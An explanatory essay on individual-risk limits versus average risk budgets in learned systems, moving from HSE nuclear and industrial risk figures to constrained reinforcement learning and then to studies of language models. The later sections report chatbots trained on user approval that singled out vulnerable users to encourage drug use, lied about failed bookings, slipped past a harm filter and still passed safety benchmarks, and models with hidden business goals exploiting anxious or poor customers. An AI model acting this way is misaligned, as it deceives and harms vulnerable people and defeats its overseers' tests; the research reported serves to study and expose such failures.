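# Limits on each person's risk and budgets on average risk in learned systems that serve many people

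## What do a limit on each person's risk and a budget on average risk each promise?

A limit on individual risk caps any one person's chance of harm over a stated period. A budget on average risk caps the average harm across everyone an activity affects, however that harm is distributed among them. British safety regulators have used individual limits since the 1980s, first in nuclear power and later across industry. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains systems to pursue a goal while limiting harm, mostly use average budgets. The difference matters when a learned system drives cars, answers questions or recommends treatment for very large numbers of people, because the system can meet its average budget while a few of them bear most of the risk.

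Individual risk is the probability that a given person, real or hypothetical, dies from a hazard or suffers some other stated harm within a stated period, usually a year. Collective risk is the number of people the hazard is expected to harm in the same period. If N people face the hazard and person i has individual risk pᵢ, the collective risk is the sum p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N, and the average risk is that sum divided by N. For a fixed population, capping the average is therefore equivalent to capping the total. An individual-risk limit L instead requires pᵢ ≤ L for every person in some class, such as workers or the public.

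Averages of this kind are poor guides to any one person's risk, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of risks from work, noted in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). People's risks differ from the average depending on where they live, how nimble they are and how well they see. Public decisions also move risk from one person to another. HSE gave the example of a dam, which endangers people living close to it but benefits people much further away.

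### HSE's figures and how firmly it holds them

The 1988 document grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to every hazard that HSE regulates. It sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk is one that HSE would rule out whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce it or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. A tolerable risk is one that society will accept for some benefit, provided that somebody controls it properly and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk is lower still, and HSE would not usually ask for further action to reduce it.

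HSE draws the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". It draws the line between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk at 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE compared that last figure with a background risk of death from all causes of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. A hazard at the lower line therefore adds about one part in ten thousand to the background risk.

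The framework combines three ways of deciding how much safety is enough, and two of them bear directly on the contrast between individual limits and average budgets. An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice it usually becomes a maximum risk above which no individual may be exposed, and no benefit to others can justify exceeding it. A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a safety measure, in money, with what the measure costs. Lives saved count as benefits whoever's lives they are. (HSE's remaining criterion is technology-based and asks for state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.)

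HSE found problems with each criterion when used alone. Equity-based limits often lead assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases, which results in overstated risks and disproportionate spending. Utility-based reasoning sets no upper bound on risk, so a measure that would protect one badly exposed person can be rejected as too expensive, however high that person's risk is. HSE therefore applied the criteria at different levels of risk. Equity governs the highest levels, where the individual limits are. Utility predominates at the middle and lower levels, but the comparison deliberately favours safety, since a measure may be refused only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Technology-based criteria supplement the others at all levels.

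HSE describes these numbers as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks. It also says that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because a hazard that puts individuals at such high risk nearly always causes public concern too, and that concern often determines whether the risk is acceptable. HSE also derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and the risks in most British industries are much lower. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,438 in construction, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 388,565 in services.

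Those rates are averages over whole industries, and an industry can average far below 1 in 1,000 while some of its workers face a risk close to that. In its earlier document, HSE gave 1 in 1,000 as the approximate yearly risk for high-risk groups within relatively risky industries such as mining. The two sets of figures come from different years and one is rounded, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio. Still, the higher risk in these groups makes the low industry rates weaker evidence that the limit has no effect.

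Individual risk has more influence in land-use planning. When a developer wants to build housing near a major chemical plant, HSE advises against permission in most cases if a hypothetical resident would face a risk of death above 10 in a million a year, and raises no safety objection if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between those two levels, it looks more closely at the site, the number of residents and their vulnerability. HSE can be this strict because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer.

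### A national average and the tenants behind it

Of the cases HSE has dealt with, domestic gas comes closest to the problem that learned systems now raise. From 1994/95 to 1998/99, the public's risk of death from gas, whether by fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, averaged 1 in 1,510,000 a year across the population of Great Britain. That is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so there was little reason to act on the average alone.

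But the risk was uneven. Some landlords skipped simple safety checks on their gas heating to save money, and their tenants, often young, faced more danger than everyone else. HSE responded with enforcement and with publicity about annual checks, and remarked that public concern in effect overrode "averaged numerical considerations".

HSE gave no figure for the tenants, so the example doesn't show whether any of them exceeded the public limit of 1 in 10,000. If one person in every 151 had carried all the risk in equal shares, each of those people would have been exactly at that limit, and the national average would still have been 1 in 1,510,000. HSE took up the tenants' case because of concern about who was suffering and why.

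### The review of 2025 and 2026

The figures are about 25 years old, and how the nuclear industry applies them is disputed. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found the sector's culture overly conservative and called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government responded in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It promised that an expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear sector should apply the terms of HSE's framework, but said it was not reviewing the framework itself.

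The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites, set a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that a site may give a member of the public. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government thought such a low target led to expensive upgrades with no benefit to health.

In July, ONR published a draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expects to publish the final text in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The draft restates HSE's figures of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as the basis of its framework. For death from radiation in an accident, it uses an upper level of 1 in 10,000 a year and a lower level of 1 in a million a year, for both workers and the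 public.

The draft mostly changes the vocabulary and the lower dose levels. ONR's (2026) consultation paper on the draft replaces "targets" with "risk indicators" and raises the dose below which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. The dose rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for people off the site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for employees who do not work directly with radiation. ONR plans to update the framework again when the government's panel has reported. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) cites an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days behind schedule, so the definitions had evidently not been settled by the end of September. The review has so far left HSE's individual limits unchanged, though ONR's use of them could still change.

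In the draft, ONR states that its risk framework has no legal status, and that the legal duty is to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. An old installation that exceeds the upper level may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down or curtailing its work.

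Alongside its individual measures, ONR has an indicator for the average radiation dose to groups of employees. It uses this average to judge collective dose, because a single cap on the total would make little sense for sites with very different numbers of workers. Having both kinds of measure is useful because an operator with only individual limits to meet could satisfy them by sharing a high-dose job among more people, without reducing the total dose.

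### The cost budget in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, usually written π. An episode is one bounded run of the system, such as a taxi trip, a conversation or a course of treatment. To bring safety into the training, the designer adds a second number, called the cost, which records harm. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 if somebody dies during the episode and 0 otherwise.

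Most work in the field then uses a model called the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken in it. Training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E_π[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E_π[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, T is the last step of the episode, and d is the cost budget. E_π is the expectation, or the average over all random outcomes when the system follows policy π. The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose average total cost per episode is no more than d. Some versions give less weight to later steps, and a designer can set separate budgets for several kinds of harm, but the constraint still applies to an expectation.

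That expectation averages over luck within an episode, such as whether a pedestrian steps out. It also averages over which episode occurs, and hence over whom the system is dealing with. No term in the inequality refers to a person, so if somebody uses the system a thousand times in a year, those uses enter the average as a thousand separate draws.

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the same constraint to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained a chatbot using one model that scored how helpful a response was and another that scored how harmful it was. They began with the stricter requirement that every response to every prompt stay below a harm threshold. Reinforcement learning could hardly guarantee that for all possible prompts and responses, so they instead limited the expected harm score over the distribution of prompts. A policy can meet this limit even if its responses to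 some prompts score well above the threshold, as long as its responses to others score far enough below it.

The CMDP mixes features of HSE's equity-based and utility-based criteria. It sets a ceiling that no amount of reward can justify exceeding, as an equity-based limit does, but the quantity under the ceiling adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, as a utility-based comparison does. HSE's limits also apply per year, while a cost budget applies per episode, so converting one into the other requires knowing how many episodes each person goes through in a year.

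### One million people

A case in which everyone has exactly one episode a year removes that complication. Suppose that a system serves one million people, that the only cost is death, and that the designer sets d at 1 in a million. Four ways of distributing the risk give these results against the budget and against HSE's limit for the public:

| How the risk falls | Expected deaths a year | Average risk | Highest individual risk | Budget of 1 in a million | Public limit of 1 in 10,000 |
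|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bears 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | met | met |
| 1,000 people bear 1 in 1,000, the rest nothing | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | met | exceeded tenfold |
| One person is certain to die, the rest bear nothing | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 | met | exceeded 10,000 times |
| Everyone bears 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | exceeded a hundredfold | just met |

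If the risk is spread evenly, each person's risk is at the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. If 1,000 people carry all of it, the expected number of deaths is still one a year and the average is still 1 in a million, but each of those people faces ten times the most HSE would tolerate for the public. The budget permits both, and it would also permit a policy that was certain to kill one particular person if everyone else faced no risk.

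With one expected death a year, the individual limit holds only if the risk is spread over at least 10,000 people. The limit also depends on whether the people at risk are workers or members of the public. If the 1,000 were employees of the company that ran the system, their risk of 1 in 1,000 would equal HSE's boundary for workers, so a distribution that is intolerable for the public would be just tolerable for them.

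The bottom row of the table shows the opposite failure, in which nobody exceeds the public limit but a hundred people can be expected to die each year. An individual limit caps the expected total only at the limit multiplied by the number of people, so the cap rises as the system gains users. HSE does not rely on the limit to prevent this, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 is still in the tolerable region, where the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE's criterion for disasters treats an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That criterion applies to many deaths in a single event, so it would not cover a hundred deaths spread across a country over a year.

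An operator cannot tell from the number of deaths whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated. If deaths are independent of one another, the chance of a year with none is 36.8 per cent whether a million people share the risk or a thousand people carry all of it. The chances of one, two or three deaths also match almost exactly. Over a decade the operator could see about ten deaths, which would be consistent with a risk of 1 in a million for everybody. To detect the concentration, the operator would have to check who had died and find that all ten came from the same thousand people.

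## Why can a policy that meets its average budget put most of the risk on a few people?

Risk ends up on a few people when the policy can identify them and gets more reward per unit of risk from them than from everyone else. This can happen without any designer intending it, because training under a budget on average risk trades reward against harm.

### The price of risk

Suppose a policy can treat each person either boldly or cautiously over a year. Bold treatment of person i brings a benefit bᵢ and a risk of death pᵢ, while cautious treatment brings neither. Let xᵢ be the probability that the policy treats person i boldly, and let the budget allow D expected deaths in total. The training problem is then:

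maximise b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_N x_N  subject to  p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N ≤ D

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the constraint with a penalty. The algorithm subtracts an amount λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, from the benefit for every expected death, and looks for the policy with the greatest benefit after that penalty. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that average budgets are popular partly because benefit and risk are sums of the same form, so an algorithm can merge them into one quantity. With the right λ, the merged problem has the same best value as the original. This property, strong duality, holds for constrained Markov decision processes in general, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*.

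Once the penalty λ per unit of risk is fixed, person i contributes xᵢ(bᵢ − λpᵢ) to the total, regardless of how anyone else is treated. The best policy therefore treats person i boldly if bᵢ/pᵢ is above λ and cautiously if it is below. This amounts to ranking people by benefit per unit of risk and working down the list until the budget is used up. People whose ratio exactly equals λ may get bold treatment with a probability between 0 and 1.

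The policy uses the same λ for everybody because it has only one constraint, and its rule doesn't account for the risk a person already bears. If somebody comes back and a second bold treatment has the same benefit and risk as the first, their ratio is unchanged, so the policy gives that person the bold treatment again.

Diminishing returns would make the risk less concentrated. If each extra unit of risk brought a person less benefit than the one before, the policy would stop adding risk for that person once the next unit's benefit fell below λ. But people would reach that point at different levels of risk, and some of those levels could exceed a limit on individual risk.

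### Two groups and three solutions

This example uses the same population of one million people as the earlier table, but the budget is 2 expected deaths a year, or an average annual risk of 2 in a million. Group B contains 10,000 people, and treating one of them boldly yields a benefit of 50 at an annual risk of 2 in 10,000. Group A contains the other 990,000 people, and treating one of them boldly yields a benefit of 1 at an annual risk of 1 in 100,000.

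Group B yields 250,000 units of benefit per expected death (50 divided by 0.0002), compared with 100,000 for group A. The average-only policy therefore starts with B, and treating all of B boldly uses exactly the whole budget. Any λ between 100,000 and 250,000 gives this result.

| Rule | Chance of bold treatment | Risk in B | Risk in A | Total benefit | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
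| Average budget only | B 100%, A 0% | 2 in 10,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 2 |
| Budget plus a cap of 1 in 10,000 per person | B 50%, A about 10% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million | 350,000 | 2 |
| Budget plus equal risk for all | B 1%, A 20% | 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 203,000 | 2 |

With only the average budget, one per cent of the population bears all the risk, at twice HSE's limit for the public. The cap moves one expected death from B to A. That gives up 250,000 units of benefit in B and gains 100,000 in A, so total benefit falls by 150,000 units, or 30 per cent. Equal risk moves almost all the expected deaths to A and reduces total benefit by 59 per cent. The expected number of deaths is the same under all three rules, but the rules differ in who bears the risk and in the total benefit.

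In the capped and equal-risk solutions, the policy in effect runs a lottery. If bold treatment is all or nothing for the year, half of B get a risk of 2 in 10,000 and the other half get none. Each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 before the draw, but 5,000 people are over the limit after it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) distinguishes equal treatment *ex ante*, before a random draw, from equal treatment *ex post*, after it. It reports an observation that democratic societies usually adhere to the *ex post* sense, though they accept exceptions such as randomised experiments.

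If the cap had to hold after the draw, nobody in B could have bold treatment. The whole budget would go to 200,000 people in A, and the benefit would be 200,000, slightly less than under equal risk. Where each person has many episodes a year, the policy can avoid the problem by giving everyone in B bold treatment in half of their episodes.

All three solutions have two expected deaths, so we can't choose between them by comparing expected deaths. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with one unit of harm to distribute among 100 people. One named person could bear it for certain, two people could each have a 50% chance of bearing it, or all 100 could each have a 1% chance. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. When a model includes this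 tendency, the allocation with the least total *perceived* harm splits most of the unit equally between two people and leaves nearly everybody else with no risk. Heidari and colleagues offer this as an explanation of people's preferences and expressly don't recommend it. Still, it means that people may not always prefer to spread risk, and the two people in the model would each bear a risk thousands of times higher than HSE's limit for the public.

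### When risk does not concentrate

A policy that cannot distinguish A from B has to treat everyone boldly with the same probability. The budget allows a probability of 16.8 per cent, which gives a total benefit of about 250,000. The risk is then about 1 in 30,000 in B and about 1 in 600,000 in A, both within the public limit. Group B still bears far more than its share of the risk, because bold treatment is 20 times as dangerous for its members. Such a policy does not add to the concentration of risk, but it does not remove the concentration that comes from some people being more vulnerable. If a small group were vulnerable enough, its members' risk could exceed the limit even under this policy.

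Concentrating risk also has no advantage when everyone has the same benefit and the same risk. Every way of using up the budget then gives the same total benefit, unless returns diminish, in which case an even spread is strictly better. When the solutions are tied, an algorithm could still settle on a concentrated one by following some irrelevant difference between people, unless people also look alike to the policy.

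Personalisation removes the protection people have when a policy cannot tell them apart. In the example, a policy that learns to recognise group B doubles the total benefit, from about 250,000 to 500,000, while expected deaths stay at two. But the risk to each person in B rises sixfold, and a developer who tracked only total benefit and average risk would not see that increase.

Memory matters because each person's risk builds up over a year of episodes. Suppose a million people each use a system 100 times a year, and the policy acts boldly in one per cent of episodes, each time with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If it picks those episodes at random, each person averages one a year, for an annual risk of 1 in 100,000. If it always picks the same 10,000 people, each of them has 100 a year, for an annual risk of about 1 in 1,000. The average risk per episode is 1 in 10 million in both cases.

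A policy can pick the same people repeatedly because of fixed traits such as age, which are the same in every episode. A policy with memory can also select people by traits that only become visible over time, such as how someone responded to earlier treatment. Memory lets the policy count how much risk a person has already borne, but an average budget doesn't reward it for using that count.

### Why pooled outcomes cannot reveal it

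For yes-or-no harms such as death, replacing the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes cannot fix this problem if the measure uses only pooled outcomes. Pooled outcomes record how often harm occurred, with no link to the people it happened to.

The proof is short. Choose one of the N people at random, and let Y be 1 if that person dies during the year and 0 otherwise. Then:

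P(Y = 1) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N = p̄  and  P(Y = 0) = 1 − p̄

Here pᵢ is the risk that person i bears under the policy, and p̄ is the average risk. Y has only two possible values, so p̄ determines its whole distribution. Two policies with the same average risk therefore produce the same distribution of Y, however differently they spread the risk across people. Any measure computed from that distribution must have the same value for both policies.

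Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst stated fraction of cases, is such a measure. For the worst fraction α of yes-or-no outcomes, it equals p̄/α or 1, whichever is smaller. In the two-group example, the CVaR of the worst one per cent of outcomes is 2 in 10,000 under all three rules. That happens to equal group B's true risk under the average-only policy but is a hundred times anybody's risk under the equal-risk policy. A chance constraint, which requires that harm occur in no more than a stated fraction of cases, has the same limitation, because for a yes-or-no harm that fraction is the average.

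Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a related result for models whose predictions are either right or wrong. They studied training methods that reweight the data, within set bounds, to make the model's error rate as high as possible, and then minimise that worst-case rate. The worst-case error rate ranks models exactly as the ordinary error rate does until it reaches its ceiling of 1, because the reweighting puts more weight on every mistake, whoever it affects.

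A strict enough limit on pooled CVaR does protect groups, but only by lowering the total risk. If the average risk is at most 1 in a million, no group making up one per cent of the population can average more than 1 in 10,000, because that alone would push the population's average over the limit. Individuals within the group could still exceed 1 in 10,000. To guarantee that none of a million people did, the average would have to be at most 1 in 10 billion.

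The three solutions differ in conditional risk, the risk a policy creates for someone given what is known about them, before chance decides the outcome. CVaR over the one per cent of *people* with the highest conditional risk is 2 in 10,000 under the average-only rule, 1 in 10,000 under the cap (before any draw) and 2 in a million under equal risk. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) showed in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that CVaR of conditional risk gives the average loss of the worst-off subgroup above a chosen size, even when nobody knows in advance which subgroup that is.

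They also showed that pooled outcomes can mislead when harm comes in degrees. In a simulated prediction task, 85 per cent of cases had noisy outcomes and 15 per cent had none of that noise. The model with the lowest overall average loss had an average loss of 1 on the 15 per cent and about 0.8 on the rest. But the highest individual losses were mostly in the majority, where they arose by chance from the noise, so a method that concentrated on the worst outcomes concentrated on the group with the lower average loss.

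Measuring conditional risk directly requires repeated observations of the same person, or of people with the same relevant traits. Duchi and colleagues proved that the estimate becomes accurate as both the number of people and the number of observations per person grow, but warned that repetition is often impossible when each case is a unique individual. Death is an extreme case because it can happen only once to each person.

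Detecting unequal risk takes much less data when deaths are compared by group. If everyone in the example faced equal risk, the chance of the first two deaths both being in group B would be 1 in 10,000, so two deaths there would be strong reason to suspect that the risk is unequal. But the operator can make this comparison only if it has recorded the trait that separates B from A. The operator could also detect the pattern before anyone dies by logging whom the policy treats boldly and estimating the risk in each case, but the result would be only as reliable as those estimates.

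The proof concerns a person drawn at random, but a regulator may count deaths in a fixed population each year, and that count depends slightly on how the risk is spread. If deaths are independent, the variance of the yearly total is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which for a given average risk is greatest when everyone bears the same risk. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, with three buildings in an earthquake zone and enough protection for two. Fully protecting two buildings means that exactly one will collapse. Sharing the protection equally gives each building a one-in-three chance of collapse and makes the total uncertain.

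At the risks in the two-group example, the effect is too small to help. The variance of yearly deaths is 1.9996 under the average-only policy and 1.999996 under equal risk. Detecting that difference reliably would take hundreds of millions of years of records, even if the population never changed.

### Harmed users leave the average

People whom a system serves badly may stop using it, and the average then leaves them out. If 900 users suffer some non-fatal harm at a rate of 1 per cent and another 100 at a rate of 20 per cent, the average is 2.9 per cent. If those 100 leave, the average falls to 1 per cent, although the system is no safer for anyone who stayed.

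Retraining can make the problem worse, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). In each round of their model, the higher a group's losses, the smaller the share of its users who stay. Some new users arrive, and the system is then retrained on whoever is present. A group that shrinks has less weight in training, so its losses rise and more of its members leave.

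The process can start without any initial unfairness. One simulation began with two groups of equal size and a classifier that was accurate on both. Chance differences in accuracy left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger group. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data, and the classifier performed badly on it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to each type tweets in one of the dialects, rate the system and say whether they would keep using it. A live experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers put these answers into their model to simulate retention. With ordinary average-loss training, the simulated retention rate for the minority dialect was about 0.7, against 0.85 with a method that guarded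 against high losses in small groups. The experiment supports the link between poor service and wanting to leave, but it doesn't measure how many real users would leave, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

Fatal harm automatically removes a person from the system, so someone who dies early in the year contributes no more episodes. An auditor can avoid both distortions by following everyone who was using the system at the start of the year, including those who leave.

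### Unsafe episodes cancel against safe ones

Averages can also hide harm over time, while the policy is still learning. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy in use in episode k, and d the budget. Researchers measure how far K episodes of learning broke the budget in two ways:

soft violation = max(0, (C₁ − d) + (C₂ − d) + … + (C_K − d))

hard violation = max(0, C₁ − d) + max(0, C₂ − d) + … + max(0, C_K − d)

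Soft violation lets an episode under budget offset one over it, an effect that *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls "error cancellations". Suppose the budget is 2 in a million and the policies' risk alternates between 4 in a million and zero from one episode to the next. After 1,000 episodes, the soft violation is zero, but the hard violation is 1 in 1,000 and still growing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes while soft violation stays at zero.

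The alternation comes from the way many algorithms set λ, the penalty on risk. They raise λ when the policy exceeds the budget and lower it when the policy is under budget. A high λ produces an overcautious policy, so λ falls, and the next policies take too much risk again. The average of all these policies approaches the right answer, but the latest one may keep swinging around it. Müller and colleagues observe that driving too carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing a car in this one. They added terms that damp the swings and proved that hard violation then grows more slowly than the number of episodes in problems with finitely many states and actions.

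Such a guarantee still allows some unsafe episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that, over K episodes, the number in which its algorithm breaks the constraint by at least ε grows no faster than about √K/ε. These episodes become a smaller share of the total as K grows, but the people in them bear the extra risk. An algorithm can avoid violations in every episode only if it starts with a policy already known to be within budget, as Yu, Lee and colleagues explain in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024). Otherwise, it has no safe way to begin learning.

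Risk can concentrate on a few people even when hard violation is zero. Hard violation doesn't let a policy that is under budget in one episode offset a policy that is over budget in another, but each Cₖ is still an average over everyone who might turn up for that episode. In the two-group example, the average-only policy meets its budget in every episode, so its hard violation is zero, yet everyone in group B bears twice the public limit.

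## Have trained language models harmed a minority while looking safe on average?

Researchers have trained a language model that harmed a small group of simulated users and treated the rest well, and standard safety tests did not reveal the harm. Models trained under a limit on average harm have also kept producing many unsafe responses. Evidence from assistants in public use is weaker. It shows that a small share of users are in serious distress, but it does not measure how much harm the assistants cause them.

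### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on approval from its users, such as a thumbs-up, instead of on ratings from paid annotators. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the chatbot towards the approved responses and away from the disapproved ones before the next round.

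The experiment covered four kinds of conversation. Simulated users wanted something like therapy for a problem such as gambling or drug use, help with a booking that always failed because of a technical error, advice on whether to try something harmful, or answers to political questions. When every user rewarded bad responses, the chatbot learned to encourage addictions, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and agree with extreme political views.

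Not all real people would reward harmful advice in therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rated sound advice higher, but a minority were "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles contained hints of independence. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

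A chatbot that harmed every gameable user and nobody else would give harmful advice in only 2 per cent of conversations, so it would meet a budget on average risk set at that rate. The experiment did not test such a budget directly, because training only maximised average approval. The chatbot could win approval from both gameable and other users only by treating them differently. The result therefore shows that a language model can learn to single people out, which is what lets risk concentrate under an average budget.

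Researchers tested a chatbot trained with 10 per cent gameable users on two versions of the same man, who was three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small dose. When the profile instead described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the chatbot's written reasoning stated the aim of helping him see the dangers of relapse.

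The chatbot could learn the harmful behaviour without being told which users were gullible. In further tests, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the cues. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. Removing sensitive traits from user profiles would therefore offer limited protection, since a harmless trait that correlates with vulnerability can serve as a cue.

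When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the chatbot could tell users apart only from how they replied, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, because when the chatbot cannot reliably tell which users are gameable, harmful advice earns less reward on average if few users reward it.

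### Safeguards and tests that missed the harm

Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. The researchers also used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This filter often reduced harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter had let through.

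In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions explicitly classed hiding errors from the user as deception.

Williams and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on two public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, so a developer relying on the scores could have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had worked.

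The likely reason is that the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. An evaluator would need conversations like those used in training to find this behaviour, and outside evaluators usually don't have them. Even an evaluator who had them could miss it. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 users would include two gameable users on average, and none 13 per cent of the time.

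### What simulated users leave open

Williams and colleagues chose the 2 per cent figure, and it does not estimate how many real people would reward harmful advice. The simulation also can't show whether people would follow the advice or come to harm. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and did not try to measure how often it does. They judged that repeatedly deploying and retraining a chatbot on real users would be very costly and might be unethical.

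They argue that the result matters even if only a few users give this kind of feedback, and that users have ordinary reasons to give it. A user may rate a response before its bad effects appear, or may not see everything the chatbot did. The researchers also cite a study with real participants by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating them. That study used factual and coding questions, where less was at stake. Paid annotators are also harder to target individually, because a model usually knows nothing about who will rate it.

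Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after training on simulated approval. All of these models date from 2024, but later work has tested newer ones in a different way.

### Hidden goals and customers who disclose a weakness

A business can make an assistant manipulative without training it, by giving it an instruction that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 language models would take advantage of vulnerable customers when given such an instruction. They first asked each model to choose between two options in everyday decisions, such as whether to take a voucher or a refund for an airline ticket. Where a model clearly preferred one option, they instructed it to promote the other. They collected 619,600 replies.

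Customers in the study disclosed one of four vulnerabilities, and a matched message from each customer stated the opposite. One might say that money was very tight, for example, and the matching message would say that it was no problem. Two other language models judged whether each reply used the disclosed situation to push the business's option. The researchers then measured targeting as:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, matched customers)

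A positive number means that the business's goal increased exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for the others. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Models and instruction | Distress | Money worries | Low knowledge | No one to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, goal only | +6.7 | +10.4 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| Nine open models, told to hide the goal | +0.4 | +10.2 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
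| Six closed models, goal only | +8.7 | +9.0 | −6.8 | −0.6 |
| Six closed models, told to hide the goal | +7.0 | +14.9 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Anxious customers and those short of money fared worse than their matched controls, but customers who knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know more. In one conversation, Gemini-3.6-Flash had been instructed to keep an anxious person with a head injury from going to an emergency department. It told them that, since they felt so overwhelmed, they should sleep it off at home.

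The overall rate at which models push the goal could easily hide this pattern. When the open models had to conceal the goal, the share of replies that pushed it fell from 54.1 to 26.2 per cent, but the extra exploitation of people with money worries barely changed, from 10.4 to 10.2 points.

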